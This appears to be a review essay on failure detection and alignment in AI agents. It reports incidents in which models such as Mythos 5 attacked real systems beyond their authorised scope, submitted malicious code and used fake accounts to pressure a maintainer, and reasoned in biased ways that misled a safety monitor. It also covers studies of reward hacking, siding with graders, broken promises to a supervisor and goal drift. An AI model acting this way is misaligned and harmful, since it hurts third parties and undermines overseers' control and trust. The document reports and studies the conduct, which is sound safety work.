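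Mythos 5 also never ran a systematic test of whether the internet it had reached was real. A possible reason is that, by the formula for the value of checking a belief, checking is worth nothing to an agent that would do the same thing either way. Five times, the model saw signs that the network was real and remarked that its next step would succeed in either case. This was true for finding the secret, but whether the network was real mattered only to strangers who might be harmed. An agent that gives their losses too little weight will see little point in checking, and from the outside it will look like an agent that failed to notice. None of the five remarks came while the model was considering a harmful action, so they are only a hint that it reasoned this way.

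Reminding the model of the rules worked less often as the model took more turns after the reminder. The researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder it never stopped. This resembles the behavior of the agents that ignored an instruction to read the documentation unless it was next to the request. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model's recent actions lead it to ignore an instruction it would otherwise obey, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely.

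Pointing out the inconsistency didn't help much either. When the model conceded a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

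### Recognising that a target is real

The internal research model seems to have examined more carefully whether its environment was real. When its target machine shut down, the model looked elsewhere, then spent a long time reasoning and running experiments to determine whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Its interpretation of the evidence was less biased than that of Mythos 5, but it still favored this conclusion. The model judged 31% of the observations from this period to be signs of a real system, while separate instances judged 66% that way.

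About 600 actions later, the model saw the name of a company it recognised as real, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign. But when researchers restarted the model at that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays, which made the original decision to stop look more like luck.

A small chance of stopping can add up. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 about 90% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

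Evidence that the company was real affected the model's behavior. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. When its instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

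The early version of Opus 4.6 noticed its failure and responded sensibly, but it had no working way to stop. It had accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

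Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and the model wrote that the company's website was real. Asked about it at points throughout the attack, it agreed that the company was real 89% of the time. It also answered that it was authorised to access the company's system 75% of the time, apparently because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. The researchers tested which belief was driving its actions:

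| Added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice from the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that. Its mistake was believing it had permission, and it could have corrected this without outside help. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. Without these questions, it raised ownership or permission in 1.5% of replays.

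### From false belief to biased reasoning

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two alignment problems behind the incidents. The September assessment called the first problem biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing. It called the second recklessness. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

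Some of this could be ordinary belief inertia, which the household agents showed even though they had nothing obvious to gain from it. But inertia doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5's answers depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators wouldn't see. The effect is fairly small, but it suggests that the model adjusts what it reports as well as what it concludes.

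The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. These translations can contain invented details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The other methods also have limits. A model's written reasoning leaves out some of what determines its actions, and its answers to questions vary with the wording. The replays began partway through each run, so a model may have continued an attack partly because it was already attacking in the record. Other language models did most of the grading, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It has signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,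 to carry out an independent investigation with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training of Mythos 5. Models may learn to expect simulations because so much of their training takes place in them. That expectation would usually be right, but a model that relied on it would have no way to detect when it no longer held. Anthropic's choice of which version to release also contributed. It had trained one version with some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, but released a version trained without them, which employees found more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more such training scored a median of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

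### A second incident, with the internet switched on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found similar behaviour in its tests that July. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI reported that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a configuration error can't explain the behaviour.

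In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It described the people involved as "personas" in the exercise, but they were real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model was working from, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",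 it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

In Anthropic's replays, one blunt line was enough to stop the original plan. This may be consistent with AISI's result, because Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminder also had much less effect after only a few turns. But the tasks differed too, and AISI let the model run for up to 50 turns, compared with five in Anthropic's experiment.

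Mythos 5 wasn't the only model whose actions conflicted with its answers. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said, if asked, that doing so would cause real harm. Without being asked, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in their reasoning in 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. An agent's answers can therefore suggest a much better understanding of its situation than its actions do.

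When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the models directly whether the maintainer was real, every model gave some reasons that didn't support its answer. A common one was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such files too. Every invalid reason the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion would presumably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

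Newer models did better in simulated versions of these situations, but by how much depends on the test. AISI built 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, and used a program that actively tried to provoke one:

| Model | AISI: attempted delivery | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
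|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both sets of figures come from simulated tests, where a model that concludes its surroundings are simulated is correct. This makes it hard to tell whether the model reached that conclusion through bias or good reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the newer Claude models suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. The models may have behaved better for that reason, in which case the improvement wouldn't carry over to situations that don't look like a test.

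### When the monitor reads the agent's excuses

An external check might have caught what the agent missed. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor, a second model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

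This kind of check is external in that another model performs it, but that model got its information about the situation from the agent it was checking. The stock database had the same limitation, because someone had copied it from the robot's map.

Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. For the internal research model, the monitor raised an alert only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor didn't flag the agent's actions or their results, perhaps because it is hard to tell from those alone that the systems belonged to outsiders.

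### Two cases from the road

Driverless cars have misread their situation outside tests. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in its January 2024 report that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car responded by moving out of the way of traffic, which would have been reasonable after a minor bump. It had detected that something was wrong but misidentified the problem. A car with no collision detection might have driven on, but a car that stopped after any collision and waited for a person would have done less harm than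 one acting on its own diagnosis. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash.

The cause is less clear in a case from November 2026. California barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says there were no collisions or injuries. The cars may have failed to detect the closure, relied on a map that didn't show it, or detected it and misjudged what it meant. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars had presumably detected them as objects, which suggests that it misjudged what they meant.

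Waymo's own analysis found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Cars with this record can still mishandle rare situations such as freeway closures, which make up too little of their driving to have much effect on the overall crash rate.

Cases like these can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often. The six runs that Anthropic found in July were about one in every 23,500 it searched, but most of the others may never have given a model the chance to reach a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's challenge, where the internet was open by design. The known cases also include only failures that someone noticed. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, and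 the two affected organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't detected anything.

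## How can failure detection be built into an agent?

An agent that predicts the result of each action can notice a failure whenever the result differs from its prediction. Researchers made this the basis of goal-driven autonomy, a design they named in 2010, before agents ran on language models. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) describes its four steps. The agent compares what it observes with what it expected, looks for an explanation of any mismatch, uses that explanation to consider new goals, and chooses which goal to pursue. In the paper's example, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship spots an unknown vessel. The convoy can abandon the delivery and return to port, or wait while the escorts investigate. An agent that could revise only its plan would keep looking for other ways to make the delivery.

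### Choosing what to expect

The agent also has to decide which expectations to check. Suppose the warehouse robot has to put three loads on the battery shelf, and a clerk removes the first load while the robot is fetching the second. Dannenhauer and colleagues compare five kinds of expectation:

| Kind | What the robot checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whether its next action is possible | It doesn't find out whether the action worked. |
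| Immediate | Also whether the action had its intended effect | It doesn't notice that the first load has gone. |
| Eager | Everything it believes about the warehouse | It spends effort on facts that have nothing to do with batteries. |
| Informed | Whether the effects of all its actions so far still hold | Some of those effects may not matter for the rest of its plan. |
| Goal regression | Only what the rest of its plan needs | The list may be wrong if it has to make a new plan. |

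A robot that checks informed expectations after every action won't wrongly believe that it has reached its goal. An agent with immediate expectations might put out a fire, move on, and never learn that the fire had started again. To save effort, Dannenhauer and colleagues also define agents that check informed expectations only every 2, 5, 10 or 20 actions. These agents check the goal itself before they stop, which is similar to the read-back that helped agents whose tools had changed. Finding a plan with the lowest sensing cost is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe means that no efficient general method exists.

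An agent needs to catch some failures before they happen, rather than wait for a mismatch between what it expected and what it observes. *R-HTN* (2026) describes agents that also project their next few actions forward. If the plan would take such an agent into a forbidden zone, the agent looks for another plan that avoids the zone and still reaches the user's goal. This would suit a robot whose mistakes can't be undone, such as sending the wrong item for scrap.

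All these methods depend on how the designer describes the actions. If "unload" requires a label that reads "batteries", even a robot with no expectations would stop at the damaged-goods rack. If it requires only a flat surface at the end of aisle 2, and its only expected effect is that the boxes rest on that surface, a robot with informed expectations can check its boxes after every movement and find nothing wrong. A robot with eager expectations would detect that the shelf had moved if it could sense where the shelf was.

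### When does a gradual change become detectable?

An agent can also learn its expectations from experience by training a world model, here a neural network that predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. If the prediction errors grow larger than usual, the world or the agent's sensors may have changed. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measured how fast a sensor has to drift before these errors reveal the drift.

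Hong trained agents to move four simulated bodies, including a four-legged "Ant" and a one-legged "Hopper". After 300 normal steps, the velocity readings drifted for up to 700 steps, with an added error of ε · t after t steps of drift. The main detector raised an alarm when the smoothed prediction error stayed more than z standard deviations above its normal level for W steps in a row. Two other detectors tracked how variable the errors were and whether individual errors exceeded their usual range.

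Every combination of body and detector had a sharp threshold. Below a certain drift speed ε\*, the detector almost never raised an alarm beyond its usual false ones, and slightly above it, the detector almost always did. The threshold depended on the normal pattern of prediction errors, the strictness of the detector, and how strongly drift disturbed the predictions for that body. For any one body, the main detector's threshold roughly followed the rule

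ε\* ∝ z^α · W^β

The exponents α and β differed between bodies. Doubling z raised the threshold by about 35% for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner (α = 0.43), and by about 155% for Ant (α = 1.35). A single formula fitted the four bodies poorly, so a designer would have to measure the threshold for each new machine.

More accurate predictions didn't lower the threshold. Hopper's world model had the smallest errors of the four, but Hopper had the highest threshold. A larger network cut HalfCheetah's prediction errors by about 43% but left its threshold almost unchanged, because the detector compares each error with the usual spread of errors. If the network halves both, the result of the comparison doesn't change.

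An alarm can also come too late. With ε at 0.05, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, but the detector needed about 50 steps of evidence. Hopper was already unsteady, falling in about half the runs with almost no drift. A more sensitive detector doesn't always help, because it can also raise false alarms. For a two-legged walker, the main detector gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs, depending on its settings.

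Hong also reports that no detector caught drift that rose and fell in a regular wave, and attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out. That explanation is doubtful because the detectors use squared errors, which can't cancel. Size may be part of the reason, since the wave never exceeded ε, while the steady drift reached 700 times ε by the end of a full run. But it can't be the whole reason, because the most sensitive detectors caught steady drifts in HalfCheetah that ended at about 0.2 and missed waves that reached 0.5. It is unclear whether periodic drift is undetectable in principle or whether these waves were too small and too brief at their peaks.

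### Monitors that an agent can ignore

In Hong's experiments, nothing acted on the alarms, so the results don't show whether monitoring improves an agent's behaviour. That question is harder to answer when the agent monitors itself instead of the world. *Self Monitoring, Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* (Dannenhauer, 2016) proposed giving agents expectations about their own reasoning and planning. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested a learned form of self-monitoring in a small neural network agent on a simulated loop with five food sources and two predators.

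The network had three extra modules. One estimated the agent's confidence and measured its surprise at changes in its own internal state. Another predicted that internal state five steps ahead. The third estimated how much was happening, and this estimate adjusted how much the agent valued later rewards.

Xie connected these modules to the agent in two ways. In the add-on version, the agent received their outputs as extra inputs, which it could use or ignore. In the wired-in version, low confidence made the agent explore more during training, and surprise triggered an exchange of information between the fast and slow parts of the network. The predictions went directly to the part that chose actions.

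Xie also built a changing world, where self-monitoring ought to be more useful. The predators alternated between aggressive and passive phases, 30% of the food was poisonous but looked the same as the rest, and the agent's sensors were unreliable. The table shows how much food the agents ate per death, averaged over 20 training runs of 50,000 steps:

| Agent | Standard world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
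| Add-on modules | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| Wired-in modules | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Larger network without self-monitoring | 1.33 | 1.18 |

The add-on modules had almost no effect on what the agent did. In the run that Xie examined most closely, the confidence estimate stayed near 0.47 throughout, even around deaths. When Xie changed it by 0.5, the agent's choices barely changed. The modules only repackaged information already in the rest of the network, so the agent learned to do without them. The agent also had little incentive to rely on the confidence estimate, because no part of the training directly compared it with the agent's performance.

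Wiring in the modules raised the score in the changing world from 0.90 to 1.08. A gap this large would arise by chance in about 6% of such experiments if the wiring made no difference. However, the wired-in agent was not clearly better than one with no self-monitoring, and the larger plain network had the highest average score. Xie concludes that monitoring works better when decisions depend on it, but the gain may have come from no longer carrying useless modules, or from the extra inputs to the part that chose actions. The agents had only about 37,000 adjustable parameters, so larger ones might benefit more.

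These modules also monitored surprise at the agent's own internal state, which is the wrong signal for telling whether the agent is achieving its goal. A robot that smoothly repeats a familiar routine at the wrong rack would be failing, but its internal state would be entirely predictable.

### Memories that carry their own tests

An agent can avoid this problem by testing a belief against the world just before it uses it. Ren and Zhang, who showed how silent changes ruin an agent's notes, propose that each note should include a "derivation certificate". This is a list of the facts behind the note, with a way to look up each one again. If f_j is a lookup that changes nothing and v_j is the result it gave when the agent wrote the note, the agent may reuse the note only if

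f_j(current world) = v_j for every j

In the example of repaying a friend for dinner, the lookup identifies the owner of the phone number the user gave. If the number now belongs to a different person, the program rejects the note and the agent works out the recipient again.

After a change, agents with certificates succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with ordinary notes. Agents with no memory did almost as well, at 69%, but agents with certificates used about a quarter fewer resources per success. With certificates, agents took one irreversible action on the wrong target instead of 143. The checks rejected all 537 outdated certificates in the first attempt after a change, and irrelevant changes caused no false rejections in 3,271 checks.

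Simply letting notes expire after a fixed number of attempts worked less well. In a test with changes at irregular times, this gave a success rate of at most 70% after a change, while a more elaborate form of certificate reached 89%. That certificate identified which facts had changed, and when nothing had changed, it let the agent repeat earlier actions without calling the language model.

Certificates can still miss a change in something they don't list. To save lookups, the certificate for the most-played song in a collection covers only the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. When Ren and Zhang moved a lower-ranked item to the top, checks like this missed the change in all 18 tasks. Checking every item caught the change in all 18, but took about 28 lookups per task instead of 9. When an answer depends on many facts, rechecking them all can take as much effort as solving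 the task again.

Someone also has to decide which facts belong in the certificate. The researchers wrote a program to do this for each familiar kind of task. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, the language model wrote its own checks, and these rejected 34 of 37 outdated certificates. The other three had left out a relevant fact. With these checks, the agents succeeded in 56% of attempts after a change, compared with 37% with ordinary notes and 55% with no memory. In the warehouse, a certificate for "unload in aisle 2" would work if it made the robot read the label on the shelf, but not if it made the robot look up the shelf on its own map.

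### Catching and repairing a failure during a run

Certificates protect an agent from outdated notes, but an agent with perfect notes can still go wrong partway through a task. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested ways to catch this as it happens, mostly with small language models. One is a monitor that learns from successful runs to predict features of the agent's next step, such as its wording, its choice of tool and how long it takes. The monitor keeps a running total of its surprise:

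S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + surprise(t) − κ)

where κ is an allowance for ordinary surprise. If κ is 0.5, ten steps with a surprise of 0.8 each bring the total to 3, although no single step stands out. The whole calculation takes less than a thousandth of a second per step.

Hong tried a running total of this kind on world-model errors and got false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. Dubey's monitor did better, possibly because Dubey sets the alarm level from the highest totals in successful runs. In a direct comparison with other methods, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of successful runs.

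The monitor has to learn what is normal for each agent separately. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it distinguished failed runs from good ones no better than chance and raised false alarms in 75% of good runs. After recalibration on the second model, it rated a failed run as more abnormal than a good one with probability 0.89. Every monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps missed slow goal drift, even when it kept a running total of the surprise. Abrupt changes of goal were much easier to catch.

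Simpler checks did better where the correct procedure was known. In the comparison, an agent had to look up figures and report a total. One program recalculated the total from the figures the agent had received, and another checked that the agent had made every necessary lookup. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 good runs. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures from the same set of runs, so this result was probably too favorable. On 120 new runs, the same checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

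Dubey then used the checks to repair failures before the agent delivered its answer, whereas the Scout verifier chooses among finished attempts. The software returned each of 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there with different kinds of help:

| Help given | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Another try, with no hint | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
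| A general instruction to recheck the work | 36% |
| The details of the failure, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, naming the failed check was the only kind of help that was clearly better than another try. Adding the figures did not help further, although nearly half of those hints contained the correct total. Ren and Zhang found something similar with a weaker model, which did slightly worse after a change when it was given the old and new facts side by side. Telling an agent where to look may help more than giving it the answer, which would fit the earlier finding that desktop agents recovered much more often when they had the location of their error.

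Across all 120 runs, telling the agent which check had failed and letting it try again raised success from 52% to 73%. But retrying doesn't help when a tool is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result again. In those cases, ending the run early was the most useful response. The checks also don't test whether the tools' output is correct, so a wrong but plausible figure passes unnoticed. For example, a program that recalculated the warehouse robot's deliveries from the robot's own log would find every box accounted for, even if the log was wrong.

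### From a warning to a response

In Dubey's system, a separate program acts on the warning. A language model may have signs of trouble in its internal activity and do nothing about them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how well these models assess and regulate their own thinking. It distinguishes monitoring, in which a system judges its own work, from control, in which it uses that judgement to decide what to do next. A student who suspects that an answer is wrong is monitoring, and reworking the problem because of that suspicion is control.

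The reviewed studies find that models have some ability to monitor themselves. Leading models can predict whether they will succeed at a task better than chance, though their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with it. Long reasoning can improve a model's answers but make its assessment of them worse. There is weaker evidence that models use monitoring to control what they do. Even when a model has information that predicts how hard a task will be, it often doesn't change its approach. Van Duijn and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their textbook, and add that designers have to build in the checks that people make out of habit.

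Monitoring and control are sometimes linked. In one game designed to test self-knowledge, models used their own confidence to make choices. Training that rewards accurate self-assessment has also made models express their uncertainty more faithfully. These results are hard to compare because researchers use "metacognition" for anything from a confidence score to revising a draft, and a model that does well on one such test may do badly on another.

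A designer can also use a model's internal signs without waiting for the model to act on them. Liu and colleagues describe a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Using the probe improved decisions about when to use a tool. The model already contained the useful information, but a separate component had to turn it into a decision.

Connecting a detector to an automatic response makes its false alarms matter more. Dubey's repairs spoiled no correct runs because the checks had not flagged any. If the surprise monitor had triggered the same repairs, it would have sent about one correct run in six back for repair, and some of those might have gone wrong the second time. A less reliable detector is more acceptable when the response is harmless and takes little effort, such as rereading the label or asking a clerk.

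## Does an agent that notices its failures stay aligned?

An agent can notice a failure and do nothing about it. Mythos 5 conceded that its target might be real and carried on, and many of the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied noticed a mistake but did not recover from it. Even an agent that corrected every failure it noticed could serve the wrong goal, because it has to compare its results with some standard to notice a failure. That standard may be wrong from the start or change while the agent works, and some agents can tamper with the signal that measures their performance.

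### A goal that training never tested

The moved-coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching it and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was the same across ten training runs.

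The agent had something like a built-in monitor, a part of its network called the critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Another part, the actor, chose the moves. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference to them. An agent that ran past the coin therefore had no internal sign of failure and was succeeding by its own standard.

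The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent went through, but the actor kept running right in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had learned different goals, both wrong. An earlier write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), by jbkjr and Langosco, points out that the agent doesn't directly use the critic's estimates to choose its moves. If it had used them that way, it would have stopped at the wall, still without the coin.

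More varied training helped a great deal. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. One reader of the earlier write-up put the reduction at about two-thirds. Varied training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

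In the few levels where the coin had been moved, an agent that ran to the wall lost points. The researchers' scoring in those levels therefore provided an error signal about the goal itself, which the agent could not produce on its own.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when such levels are too rare to help. Training doesn't find a perfect agent, so they assume that it accepts any agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training situations in which the wrong goal and the intended one call for different actions. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 point in each of those and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Training may therefore accept it if

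α ≤ ε

Suppose the staff move the battery shelf on 1% of training days, and training accepts any robot within 2% of the best score. A robot that always unloads at the end of aisle 2 would pass. If it then worked in a warehouse where the shelf was somewhere else on 90% of days, it would fail on nearly all of those days.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an opponent that looks for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the opponent moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if an agent comes within ε of the best result against a perfect opponent, it falls short of the best possible score by at most ε on average in any mix of the situations available to the opponent. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, but still did so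 sometimes. The approach also needs a correct score in unusual situations, so the designers must already be able to say what they want there.

Language models can learn the wrong goal in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on questions whose right answer was always A. The model learned to choose answers by their position.

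Further training doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple text-based grid worlds with a visible reward and a separate, hidden safety score. Leading models earned high visible rewards while failing on the hidden score. Smaller models trained on the visible reward settled on a rewarding strategy before they had come across the safe one, and nothing in that reward marked this as a failure.

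### Learning to side with the grader

Moving the coin shows whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just running to the right. A model that does what its developers want is harder to distinguish from one that does whatever earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically.

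In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believes about them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learned that graders prefer the first of two equivalent coding styles and users prefer the second. The second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the first style in 90% of its programs and the second copy used it in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents had to give users the opposite preference because a model that knew only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

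They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less.

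A further test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was better at avoiding what it believed the grader would count as a failure, and whether that made it honest depended on the grader. A tester who saw only the last column would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

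The late version also followed a grader it came across by chance rather than the user. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the late version answered 4.

In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues also report on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised one model's average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in the other model, which had picked up a weaker habit of cheating.

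The remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work here. Levels with a moved coin helped because their scores were right. But when a grader and the developers disagree, the grader's score is wrong by the developers' standard, so training on more of these cases would reward the model for siding with the grader. Scores from cases where the two agree can't be used to distinguish the models.

These results come from unfinished models with artificial beliefs, and they cover only coding and a few tests of honesty. They don't show how often a released model behaves this way. The comparison between early and late versions is stronger evidence, because both went through the same procedure.

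### Goals that shift during the work

An agent can also start with the right goal and lose it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals. In one setting, the agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch.

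One measure of drift is how much less of its budget the agent invests in line with its goal when it is under pressure. An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2, and the worst possible score is 1. A second measure covers inaction, such as keeping shares that the agent should have sold.

Four models from 2024 each did 20 runs per condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores after 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to pursue profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift to a low level.

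Stronger instructions weren't enough when the agent had to switch goals. In another setting, it temporarily pursued profits as a step towards cutting emissions, then had to notice that the fund had grown large enough and return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 of its runs. But when it received emails pushing for profits and had the longest temporary phase, it kept many shares it should have sold and scored 0.72 for inaction.

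At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was following. The models whose trading drifted more also misstated their goal more often. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal or a mixture of the wrong and right goals in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This fits the idea that a drifting agent checks its work against the wrong goal, but the evidence is limited because the agent may have inferred its answer from its past trades. The original instructions were in its context throughout, so it could have checked its work against the correct goal.

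Arike and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea that drift is failed self-regulation, in which instructions lose influence as other text piles up. They replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past responses with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense responses. The agents seem to have been imitating their own record, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

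*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test with seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the trading test.

Many of the others identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. After a long temporary phase, for example, they put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental ones they already held. A misunderstanding may explain some of this. GPT-5 mini drifted when its instructions left out that the budget included existing holdings, but not when they included this.

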